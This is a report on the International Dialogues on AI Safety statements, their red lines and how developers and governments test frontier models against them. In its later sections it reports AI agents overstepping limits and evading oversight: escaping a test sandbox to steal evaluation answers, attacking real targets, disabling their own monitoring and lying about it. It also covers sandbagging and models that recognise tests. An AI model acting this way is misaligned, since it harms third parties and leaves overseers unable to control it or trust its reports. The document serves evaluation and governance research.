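# Testing and verification proposals of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and who adopted them

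## The dialogues, their signatories and what each statement asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of private meetings at which senior scientists from China and Western countries discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. The scientists worry that someone could use AI to do harm on a huge scale, for instance with a biological weapon, or that an AI system could escape human control. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, and each produced a public joint statement signed by the scientists. A good part of every statement concerns testing and proof. The signatories want developers to test their most capable models before release and show that the models are safe, and they want outsiders to be able to check the results.

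Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the second, third and fourth statements.

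The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, runs the dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. It had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board in a personal capacity. IDAIS states on its website that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. One known funder is the Packard Foundation, a charity, whose grants page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

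The IDAIS meetings are track II dialogues, in which people discuss matters of state without officially representing their governments. Official talks are called track I. American and Soviet scientists held track II talks on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the IDAIS signatories referred to that history in 2024 when they wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. Xiao Qian (2026) recounts in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the United States and China held government talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume them. IDAIS met three times during those two years.

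This freedom also means that the signatures bind nobody. Professors at Tsinghua or Berkeley cannot commit their governments to anything. The statements make recommendations but include no procedure for reporting on whether anyone follows them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted", which could mislead readers because the signatories issued the statements and no legislature passed them.

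### The five meetings

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended, and Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of them signed the statement. The organisers released it on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the text in English and Chinese with nineteen names. The signatories called for mandatory registration of powerful models, outside audits, and "red lines". If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would be shut down immediately.

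The group spelled out the red lines in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, and deceive its makers or regulators about any of these.

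The Venice meeting of 5–8 September 2024, which the Berggruen Institute co-hosted, dealt with how to tell whether a model stays within those red lines. Of the five statements, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) goes into the most detail on testing and proof. The signatories introduced early-warning thresholds, which are measured levels of capability below a red line at which stricter safety requirements begin. They also proposed an international body for national safety authorities, and research into ways for states to check what developers and other states claim.

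The fourth meeting, on deception by AI systems, took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were the local hosts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes that earlier statements had treated the danger as mostly in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and inclination to work against their makers' control. IDAIS published the full statement in English and Chinese, with a summary that lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and work on AI systems that are safe by design.

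The London dialogue of 17–19 April 2026 had a narrower focus, on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative convened it at the Royal Society. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement in both languages. The signatories forecast that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They treated loss of control as a more distant risk and said the cyber problem should serve as a warning about it.

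### Who signed

Most of the signatories are academics. A smaller group, whose main jobs are at companies that build frontier models or at bodies that test or regulate them, is more relevant to the question of who adopted the proposals.

The first signatories from industry worked at Chinese companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, as did Sam Bowman, a member of the technical staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The signatories in Shanghai included Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

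The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research centre, co-hosted the fourth meeting, in Shanghai. Two of its research scientists, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had already signed the Venice statement. The Shanghai signatory list, which is on a mirror copy of the IDAIS website, also includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute. Wei directs CAICT's AI institute. CAICT may be the most useful connection on the Chinese side because, according to Concordia AI, it plays an important part in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting in China.

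The officials closest to regulation came from Singapore. Lam Kwok-Yan, executive director of the country's AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed in Venice. Another Venice signatory, Sebastian Hallensleben, chaired the committee that drafts European technical standards for AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the London signatories.

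Nobody on the lists for the first four statements worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and no head of the American or British safety institute signed. The organisers signed their own statements, with four Safe AI Forum staff among the Venice signatories. Everyone signed as an individual, and job titles were listed only for identification, so Bowman's signature did not commit Anthropic to anything, nor did Ong's commit Singapore's government.

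### Testing, proof and verification

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a model that counted as frontier during the Ditchley Park dialogue would not count today.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a laboratory problem of the kind virologists face and compare its answers with those of specialists. Such comparisons are the basis for the London signatories' finding that in two years frontier systems went from well below PhD-level experts to above them in writing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave or produce what its safeguards should block.

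Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't show that it lacks one, because a better question might have revealed it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, makes a related distinction in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*: companies' frontier tests often look for dangerous capabilities that the developer hopes not to find, which is different from establishing that a model is safe or reliable. The Venice signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so developers should add a safety case for the most capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

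Verification means checking that a claim is true without having to trust whoever made it. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored below the danger level on a test of bioweapons knowledge. Running that test was evaluation. To verify the report, an outsider has to establish that the developer ran the test, and ran it on the same model that customers will get. The developer is unlikely to want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong Ting, lists problems for scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to solve together, including how to check independently while keeping weights and trade secrets hidden.

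An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI models; some now have "security" or "standards" in their names. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a coalition of existing institutions that appeared in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks Beijing backs it mainly to take part in global discussions, so its influence within China is uncertain.

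### What the signatories asked for

The table lists what each statement asked for, with the original verbs in quotation marks. The wording in the Shanghai row comes instead from the organisers' summary, which may not keep the statement's own verbs.

| Statement | Testing | Proof of safety | Audit | Registration | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023; text from CHAI | No separate request; developers "should also be required to share" predictions of how systems will behave in outside evaluations | Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that systems will not cross red lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training | Governments "should require" independent third-party audits of information security and model safety | "we recommend mandatory registration" of models above a capability threshold, open-source copies included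 | Nothing on checks between states; governments "should monitor" large data centres |
| Beijing, March 2024; text from IDAIS | "we should invest in red teaming and automating model evaluation" | The onus "should be on developers" to show convincingly that no system will cross a red line | An international audit of states' regulations, on which market access "should be conditioned" | "We should immediately implement domestic registration" of models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds | No methods named; "we should establish" multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms |
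| Venice, September 2024; text from IDAIS | States "should mandate" regular testing for concerning capabilities | Developers "must demonstrate" to domestic authorities that systems will not cross red lines, and "should submit" a high-confidence safety case | Safety assurances "should be subject to independent audits"; states "could require" that independent experts approve a safety case | An international body "would ensure" that states adopt model registration | States and others "should enable" research; its methods "would allow" checks on developers and "may also allow" checks on states |
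| Shanghai, July 2025; summary from IDAIS | Mandatory safety evaluations and red teaming, with monitoring before and after deployment | "require safety assurance from developers" | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026; text from Tsinghua AIR | Governments and developers "should jointly establish" cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and delayed release | No request | No private audit; oversight that gives authorities early access to test for biological risk "should be developed" | No request | No request on states' claims |

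The Venice statement uses the strongest verb in the table, saying that developers "must demonstrate" that their systems will not cross red lines. Its wording on who judges that demonstration is more cautious. States "could require" independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. A government might therefore carry out every "should" in the statement and still leave the developer free to release a model over the experts' objections.

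The Oxford text is firmer about who decides, and its Chinese version is firmer still. The English reads "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction", while the Chinese says that developers must (必须) prove the point to obtain the regulator's approval (批准), which comes close to a licence. The difference may be an accident of translation, but it means that English and Chinese readers have seen slightly different requests.

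The statements also use "audit" for two separate proposals. The signatories at Oxford and Venice wanted outsiders to examine developers. In Beijing, they wanted an international audit of each country's regulations, with access to world markets for countries that passed. A country could accept one proposal and refuse the other.

On verification between states, the Venice signatories mostly asked for funding to develop methods that might one day let one state check another. The lack of inspectors today therefore does not mean that their request was rejected. If the organisers' summary is accurate, the Shanghai request goes further, because it concerns red lines that someone can already check.

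The London statement has the narrowest scope and is the most specific about withholding a release. Its signatories wanted thresholds written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and they singled out open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release. They did not mention safety cases or registration. The omission is not necessarily a retreat from earlier proposals, since they described their cyber measures as illustrative steps.

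### How to judge uptake

Governments and companies now do many things that resemble these requests, though often only partly. Five questions help measure how closely a practice matches them: whether it is compulsory, whether it happens before release, whether whoever carries it out is independent of the developer, whether it covers the red-line risks or only one or two of them, and whether a bad result can stop the release. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a developer may be free to ignore the results of even a compulsory, independent test done before release.

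The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026 does well on two of the questions, partly meets a third and fails the other two. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the order, which directs federal agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The access comes early enough, and the government is independent of the developer. But the framework is voluntary and centres on cybersecurity, and the order rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a bad result could not by itself keep a model off the market.

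This report calls a practice a *match* if it does what a statement asked for, whatever its origin. A match counts as *attributed adoption* if its author cites the statement or there is direct evidence that the statement influenced it. The American order came two months after the London statement, but the dates alone do not prove a connection.

The Venice signatories said that their thresholds built on an "existing patchwork of voluntary commitments", such as the responsible scaling policies in which developers tie their safety measures to levels of capability. So a company that had such a policy before September 2024 matches part of the Venice statement without having taken anything from it.

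Influence is harder to establish for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow warning lines and red lines for AI at a conference in July 2024, after the Beijing statement and before the Venice one. A year later the laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that included red lines and early-warning indicators. By then researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia AI's chief executive had just signed the Shanghai one. The vocabulary and the people overlap so much that some influence seems likely, in one direction or both. Confirming it would take a citation in the framework or an account from someone who helped draft it.

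## Red lines and the tests meant to detect a model approaching them

The Beijing signatories described each of their five red lines in a sentence or two and included no numbers. They said the list was not exhaustive and asked researchers to work out how to measure the lines before any model had a real chance of crossing them. The table gives the core of IDAIS's published wording and the terms a tester would first have to define.

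| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Ability or conduct | Terms left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance"; building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts | Ability | "explicit human approval", "assistance", "improve" |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct | "unduly" |
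| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons convention | Conduct, though tests mostly measure the ability behind it | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Ability | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
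| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | Ability | "consistently" |

A test has to show different things depending on whether a red line concerns a model's abilities or its conduct. A model that can carry out a ruinous cyberattack has crossed the cyberattack line even if it never attacks anyone, so testers can find this out in a laboratory before it does any harm. Power seeking is harder to test because a model may have the skills to seize money or computing power and never use them. To learn whether it would, testers have to give it the opportunity many times, in many settings, and watch what it does.

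The weapons line fits neither category well. It concerns the help people get from a model, which depends on both the model's knowledge and whether its safeguards block access to it. The World Economic Forum (2025), which links its own red lines to the Beijing statement, instead distinguishes between harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems acting alone. Under that distinction, weapons development counts as human misuse, and the other four lines mostly concern the systems themselves.

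The deception line matters for testing the other four because those results are only as reliable as the evidence that the model is not misleading its testers. Suppose a model is good at designing pathogens but answers poorly whenever a question looks like part of a test. Its testers would record a low score and wrongly conclude that it was far from the weapons line. They would make the same mistake about replication or cyberattacks if the model hid those abilities too.

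### Early-warning thresholds

The early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement are meant to show that a model is approaching a red line before it crosses one. IDAIS asks for only limited testing of models below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it must provide a safety case and may need outside approval to go further. The threshold therefore determines how much scrutiny a model gets, yet the Venice signatories did not suggest where to set it.

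Testers need a definition of autonomous replication, for example, before they can test for it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as an AI agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in.

Next the tester divides the task into parts. *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, separates replication into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running.

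A developer could quote three different success rates for the same model, depending on the calculation. Suppose a model succeeds at the four parts of replication in 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of its attempts. These numbers, and those in the next paragraph, are invented for illustration. The average is 60%. But replication requires all four parts, and if success on one does not affect the others, the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 7%. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one complete success is 1 − 0.928¹⁰, or about 53%.

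Suppose a regulator sets the early-warning threshold at a 5% chance of completing the chain in one attempt. This model is above it, so the developer has to write a safety case and perhaps wait for approval. With a threshold of 10%, the same model would need only limited testing. The number of runs matters as well. If a model fails all 20 complete runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The tester would need 59 failures in a row to show that the rate was below 5%.

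### The framework from Shanghai

The most direct attempt to make the red lines measurable is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It guides developers of general-purpose models in identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models against them, reducing the dangers they find and deciding who in the company is responsible. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

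In this framework a red line is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator on the way to it. To place the yellow lines, the developer considers together where the model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. For example, hacking skill is more worrying in a model that has internet access and that criminals can reach. The developer uses the results to place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green means routine release with continued monitoring, and yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled release. In the red zone the developer suspends development, release or both until it has dealt with the risk. That goes further than the Venice statement, which said only that states "could require" approval by outside experts. But the developer applies the framework to itself, and nobody outside can enforce the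 suspension.

In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) listed the five Beijing red lines and credited them to IDAIS. It also described a yellow line in terms very close to the Venice statement, which it cited. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous assurance. Two of the paper's four authors, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, were Venice signatories, and a third, Zhou Bowen, was the laboratory's director. The laboratory's technical report of July 2025 takes this paper as its guide. The paper therefore adopted the dialogues' proposals with attribution, and the framework's tests are linked to the dialogues indirectly, through the paper. However, the yellow line cannot have originated in Venice, because Zhou's conference proposal, reported by Concordia AI, came two months before the Venice statement.

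Yang and colleagues also changed what a red line means. Their "45° law" is a diagram with capability on one axis and safety on the other, and the two should ideally rise at the same rate. The red lines occupy the region where capability far exceeds safety, so a very capable model could stay out of it if its safety kept pace. The Beijing wording is less permissive, since it rules out the ability itself for replication, cyberattacks and deception.

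### Results for 18 models

For the technical report, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. They came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ranged from small models that can run on a single computer to some of the strongest then on the market. All were already public, so a bad result could not have held back a release, as it could in pre-deployment testing.

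| Area tested | Closest Beijing line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Weapon development | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Self-replication | Replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Improvement, at least in name | All green |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
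| Persuasion and manipulation | None directly | Most yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | None directly | No zone assigned |

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that no model had crossed a red line, but it found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models. The seven areas it tested did not include nuclear weapons or a separate test of power seeking.

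The green result for uncontrolled AI research should be read cautiously. The Beijing signatories were worried about systems that improve themselves, but the laboratory's experiments tested for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developer's goals while pursuing others. They checked whether models answered dangerous requests, or judged the safety of their own answers, differently when nobody was monitoring them. The findings are useful, but they don't show how well a model can do AI research without people.

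The deception tests are closer to the Beijing wording. One tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The researchers gave each model 200 general-knowledge questions and recorded its normal score, then told it to aim for particular scores between 0% and 100%. A model that ignored the instruction and kept answering correctly counted as safe. When the target was below its normal score of 80%, DeepSeek-V3 missed it by an average of about 11 percentage points. QwQ-32b, an Alibaba reasoning model, missed by about 56 points.

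DeepSeek-V3 was told to underperform, so the experiment gives no evidence that any model would do so on its own initiative. But the deception red line concerns ability, and a model that can hit a chosen low score has part of the ability it would need to fool a regulator.

The cut-off between green and yellow is harder to defend. The laboratory set it at 0.4 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, and seems to have chosen that figure after looking at the results. As printed, the formula for the sandbagging score cannot produce a score below about 0.85, and it gives higher safety scores to models that were better at underperforming. This conflicts with the laboratory's finding that DeepSeek-V3 came close to the threshold, so the laboratory probably used a different formula for the reported zones. The red line on deception had no numerical cut-off. The researchers considered existing tests too unrealistic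 to settle the matter and left it to expert judgement.

### Later editions

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. It updates five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. It adds a self-replication scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. It also reports an experiment in which a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training examples were bad.

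In the cyber tests, models quickly solved problems of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They often either succeeded on the first try or failed, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. The study covered only models available by the end of January 2026, and incidents the following summer suggest that models soon got past these limits.

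The framework had reached version 2.0 by November 2026, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote the paper with Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed in Beijing. It keeps version 2.0's red and yellow lines, which cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It argues that tests for a downloadable model should trigger stricter measures at a lower level of capability, because once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and the developer can't watch for abuse or cut off a user, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers.

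Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models repeatedly to track changes over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that over one year the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

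### The dispute over self-replication

Seven months before the Shanghai laboratory found that no red line had been crossed, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had crossed the one on self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. The agent using Llama produced a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the one using Qwen did so in 90%. The researchers also reported that the agents could use replication to avoid shutdown. The lead author, Pan Xudong, later signed the Shanghai statement.

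A follow-up from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. It attributes the disagreement with other laboratories to differences in test design. Developers had mostly tested the component skills separately and found that their models fell short in planning or persistence. The Fudan team gave its agents the whole task and checked whether a copy was running at the end.

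That cannot be the full explanation. The 18 models the Shanghai laboratory tested included the two that Fudan had put over the red line. Only reasoning models landed in the laboratory's yellow warning zone for self-replication, and neither of these is a reasoning model, so both were green.

*RepliBench* has 20 groups of tasks, several of which cover obstacles that an escaped model would meet outside a laboratory, such as the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. With ten attempts at each task, the best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9. Black and colleagues concluded that current models were not yet a credible replication threat but were improving fast. The Fudan agents had an easier task, because the researchers had given them access to their own files and the weights they copied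 were already free to download.

The two sides are therefore testing different things. One tests whether a model can copy itself when nothing stands in its way, and the other tests whether it could get away from people who want to stop it. The second is the greater danger. But the Beijing signatories wrote "copy" and did not mention security measures or rented computers. The Fudan agents did make copies, so Pan and colleagues have a good case that the red line was crossed, at least on the plain meaning of the word.

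Their case is weaker on approval because the researchers instructed the agents to replicate and built the software that let them act, which looks like both approval and assistance. The follow-up describes some cases in which an agent copied itself elsewhere without being explicitly told to. Those results are more important because the human approval is missing.

These models were also weak by 2026 standards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a steep rise in the skills that replication depends on, with models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rising from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. A test that a 2024 model passed nine times out of ten can no longer distinguish one frontier model from another, so testers now need the harder version, with the obstacles left in.

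### The incidents of 2026

An incident relevant to the red lines occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cyberattacks with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model went after real targets. SoftwareSeni's *AI model risk and rogue agents*, an article from a software company, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including phishing emails to real people. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

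OpenAI disclosed that two experimental models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to an evaluation. In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, November 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents.

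These incidents come closest to the cyberattack line. The agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, which most people would call autonomous. It is harder to say whether the harm was "serious". Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. If the line covers only attacks that caused heavy losses, none of these cases clearly crossed it. But the signatories wrote "able to", and an agent that can break into Hugging Face to steal test answers could quite possibly do expensive damage there. On that reading, some models of 2026 were probably over the line. The signatories did not specify how large a loss counts as serious, and a loss that ruins a small firm would barely affect a large bank.

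The Beijing red line on power seeking depends on the word "unduly". On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). An agent with less monitoring has more freedom to act, and most people would call that an undue increase in power. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but it had not found an explanation that satisfied it. The red line covers actions and does not mention motives, so a harmless motive would not be a defence. But somebody would have to decide how much extra freedom amounts to power, because the statement does not specify this.

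One of those agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI discovered the lie, and a single lie that the developer catches does not meet the Beijing red line, which requires a system to be able to mislead its makers "consistently". A developer would have nothing to report about a model that met this standard, because it would not detect the deception. The best evidence would have to come from experiments in which researchers know the truth in advance and check whether the model can hide it.

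The relevant evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Claude models are thus helping to build better Claude models, and the Beijing red line expressly covers creating new systems with greater abilities.

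People at Anthropic still approve and take part in this work, which keeps it within the red line for now. It is unclear how long that will last as more of the work is automated. A manager might approve every training run, or might approve a research programme once and leave the agents to run thousands of experiments. Both are human approval, but only the first is explicit about each step. The signatories also asked for "assistance", so on a strict reading approval alone would not be enough if people no longer did any of the research. Because the line concerns ability, a direct test would remove the people and measure how far the models got without them. METR's estimate instead measures how much the models speed up research when working alongside people.

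None of the 2026 incidents involved weapons. The evidence on the weapons red line comes from tests, and it isn't reassuring. AISI, like the London signatories, found that models outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols. That finding does not show whether models "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design a weapon. To determine that, researchers would have to compare people using the model with similar people working without it, and then agree on how large a difference is too large.

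### Models that recognise tests

All these evaluations depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Shanghai AI Lab checked this by sending the 18 models it tested prompts designed to bypass their safety training, after telling each model either that it was in a monitored evaluation or that it was in real use with nobody watching. Most models behaved about the same in both conditions. The attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 13% of the time when the prompt described monitoring and 35% of the time when it said nobody was watching. The laboratory still kept DeepSeek-R1 in the green zone for this area, because its scoring method converted the 22-point gap into a safety score of almost 0.8.

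The experiment made the task easier for the models by stating the condition outright. In an ordinary evaluation, a model has to infer it from clues, such as a fictional company name or a suspiciously tidy task. Newer models seem to be getting better at this. When the UK institute reran its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer, better at recognizing tests, or both, and the lower attack rate alone is not enough to tell which.

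Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall when the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, so recognizing a test does not excuse the model's behavior. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort their results. For example, a hypothetical model would misbehave in 20% of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises three out of four tests and behaves perfectly in those, its testers will see misbehaviour in only 5% of runs, and they would pass it if the threshold were 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make them more certain of the wrong figure.

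This is a problem for the Venice scheme, under which models with low scores get less scrutiny. A model that hid its abilities well enough would get the least testing. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but that can be risky. In the July incident, the live internet connection that made the test realistic also let the model reach real people.

The Venice signatories asked for monitoring after release and for automatic checks that shut a model down when it operates outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. They were thinking mainly of unpredictable interactions between AI systems, but monitoring would also catch some behaviour that a model had hidden during testing. It works only where the developer can still observe the model in use, and Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models lose that ability on the day of release.

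## Testing before release in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The Venice signatories wanted governments to mandate regular testing. They also asked for outside auditors to check models before release. IDAIS wrote that these auditors would have enough access to the developer's "staff, systems and records" to verify its claims. The London signatories later asked for hacking tests before a model's release, and for the release to be delayed where warranted.

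Of the three jurisdictions, only the European Union legally requires developers to test. Britain has the oldest government testing body, but companies can refuse it access. The US federal government's voluntary scheme focuses on hacking, and California's law mostly requires developers to publish and follow their safety procedures.

### How the British institute tests a model

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department. It opened in November 2023, so its work cannot have begun as a response to the Beijing or Venice statements. It has no legal power to make companies hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on their goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

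The developer and the institute therefore start by negotiating the terms on which the institute can use a model, usually one not yet released. If those terms give testers only the version customers will get, they mostly learn how well its safeguards work. To find out what the model itself can do, they need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. No law sets how long they have, so a developer in a hurry can leave them little time.

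The testers then run the model on tasks in the areas that worry them most, chiefly cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the skills a model would need to escape control. They use Inspect, a free software framework that the institute wrote and several other national institutes, including the American one, have adopted. The developer learns the results and can fix the problems the testers found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

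The institute's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, described above, is unusually well documented because it went wrong. The model attacked real targets through an internet connection that the testers had provided because a real attacker would have one. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the institute's response. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

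The institute could pause its own tests, but it had no power to stop Anthropic from selling the model. Anthropic itself decided to hold back an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026. IIC's *Regulatory Watch April 2026* (2026) reports that the company's developers had found this version "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave it privately to companies such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the British institute also tested it.

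Another government can also delay the British institute's testing. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month.

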